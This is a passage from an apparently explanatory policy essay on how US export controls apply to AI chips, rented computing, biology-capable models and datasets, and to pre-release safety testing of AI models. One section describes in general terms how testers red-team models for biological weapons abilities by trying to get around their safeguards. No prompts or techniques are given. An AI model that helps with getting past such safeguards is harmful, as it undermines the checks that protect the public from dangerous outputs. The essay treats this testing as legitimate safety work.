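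BIS answers at the start of the rule that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls". It thinks companies that can't freely buy the chips shouldn't be able to rent the same computing power. This is a better explanation of why BIS wanted the rule than of why the Act permits it.

Its better legal argument is probably that a change of use abroad counts as a transfer, and a data centre's chips can reasonably be said to have changed use when it starts serving Chinese AI companies instead of local banks. But BIS spent years treating cloud customers as buyers of a service rather than recipients of a computer.

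BIS's weakest claim is that the 2023 control always covered a data centre's main remote customer. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS told genuine data-centre operators in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the guidance didn't require them to stop using their chips. The assurance covered only activities consistent with the EAR, so it doesn't strictly contradict the later claim. But an operator with one large Chinese customer could easily have read the assurance and thought it was complying with the rules.

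The question may stay open for some time unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so companies have few ways to test the rule before BIS penalises one of them.

For biology, BIS's authority is firmest when it decides whether to license new chips. For example, it could approve chips for a Malaysian data centre on the condition that nobody uses them to train models on certain viruses. The operator would still need a way to know what its customers were training.

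### Safety testing and the existing controls

AI companies test their general-purpose models for dangerous biological abilities before release. Testers ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, try to get around its safeguards, and record how easily they succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls already hinder this work, because the prompts, answers and reports can contain controlled information, and many of the best experts are foreign nationals. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company may have to delay releasing its model, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

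The EAR are probably the smaller obstacle. Companies can share certain biological technology without a licence with people from the Australia Group countries. These include Canada, Britain and the EU members, which Bloomfield and colleagues say many of the experts come from. There is also an exception for some government biodefence work.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover military items, including biological agents specifically designed or modified for military use, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover information about such agents. If a model's output describes how to weaponise anthrax, a British tester may need the department's approval to read or even discuss it. Both agencies can grant named people approvals that last several years, which helps with a permanent team but is less useful when a company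 suddenly needs a new specialist.

Even an all-American team has some reason to worry, because the EAR bar Americans from performing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. This is broader than the wording BIS quoted in 2009, which required the service to assist directly. Someone who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might wonder whether that counts as helping to design a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think it plainly should not, but BIS had given no explicit guidance when they wrote.

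They propose that BIS and the State Department:

- confirm that genuine safety testing doesn't breach the ban on assisting weapons programmes;
- explain which licences testers should use, and decide applications by a guaranteed deadline;
- create exceptions for approved organisations that work with screened experts from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits.

They would extend the same treatment to chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, which companies usually do at the same time.

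It is less clear how much harm the controls have done. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test without individual licences. The essay gives no example of a test that a company cancelled or cut short. Bloomfield and colleagues also recognise that the controls have a benefit, because a developer that could be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to test the model carefully. Their remedies would keep that incentive, and any drawbacks seem small compared with the risk of missing a dangerous ability.

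### What an inspector could see

A control that is lawful may still be unenforceable. Chips are by far the easiest of these things to inspect:

| Object | What an inspector could check | What would usually stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chip | Its type, speed, serial number and location | What it is computing |
| Rented cluster | Contracts, bills, the number of chips and who owns the customer | The customer's code and data |
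| Small model | Whether a file exactly matches known weights | Other copies, and the origin of an altered version |
| Dataset | Who downloaded it from a managed database | What they did with it, and whom they gave it to |

Under the January 2026 policy, an independent American laboratory must test H200 chips before they can go to China. The laboratory can choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury. DNA models can't be checked this way because they aren't physically shipped.

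An inspector checking a rented cluster depends on the data centre's records. These can be enough to establish ownership, which also leaves traces in company registers and contracts. It is much harder to establish what the cluster is being used for. The person who wrote to BIS in 2008 said that providers couldn't see what program a customer was running, and even now a data centre that promises its customers confidentiality may not check.

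Small models are nearly impossible to control once they have left the developer. The version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, less than many films. An inspector who found an exact copy at a laboratory could identify it, but a little further training changes the weights, and the laboratory could then claim that it had trained the model itself. Datasets can be even smaller. A coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long, so as plain text it takes up less space than a typical phone photo.

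BIS can still use emails, access logs or a tip from a colleague to punish people who break such rules. The threat of punishment would probably deter an American drug company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it would do much less to deter a foreign weapons programme that needs only one copy.

### What an extension to biology would have to specify

If BIS decided to control models able to design working viruses that infect people, it would need a definition that developers could apply before sharing the weights with anyone. Because training compute is a poor guide to this ability, the definition would have to be based on a test of the finished model. BIS would have to name the test, who is qualified to run it and the score that triggers the control. It would also have to let foreign experts take part without a separate licence for each conversation.

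BIS would also have to decide whether to keep the exclusion for published material. If it did, a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights. If BIS removed the exclusion for models that failed the test, developers would need a decision before release, so the rule should set BIS a deadline. University groups would need to know when in a project their work stops counting as fundamental research.

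Many customers would use such a model on the developer's server without receiving its weights. Under the 2014 opinion's reasoning, the developer hasn't exported any software to them, so BIS would have to specify which of the model's answers count as controlled technology. It would also have to say whether foreign researchers in American laboratories can use the model.

A rule for rented computing would have to specify what data centres must ask their customers. Data centres could reasonably ask customers to declare whether they are training on data from human viruses, and keep the answers, but they couldn't realistically inspect every customer's code. The rule would also have to cover small biology runs regardless of the computing power used, since the existing limit applies only to large amounts. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to require licences for rentals inside the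 United States.

To control data, BIS could borrow the tiers in the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, but it would need other countries with capable virology laboratories to adopt them too.
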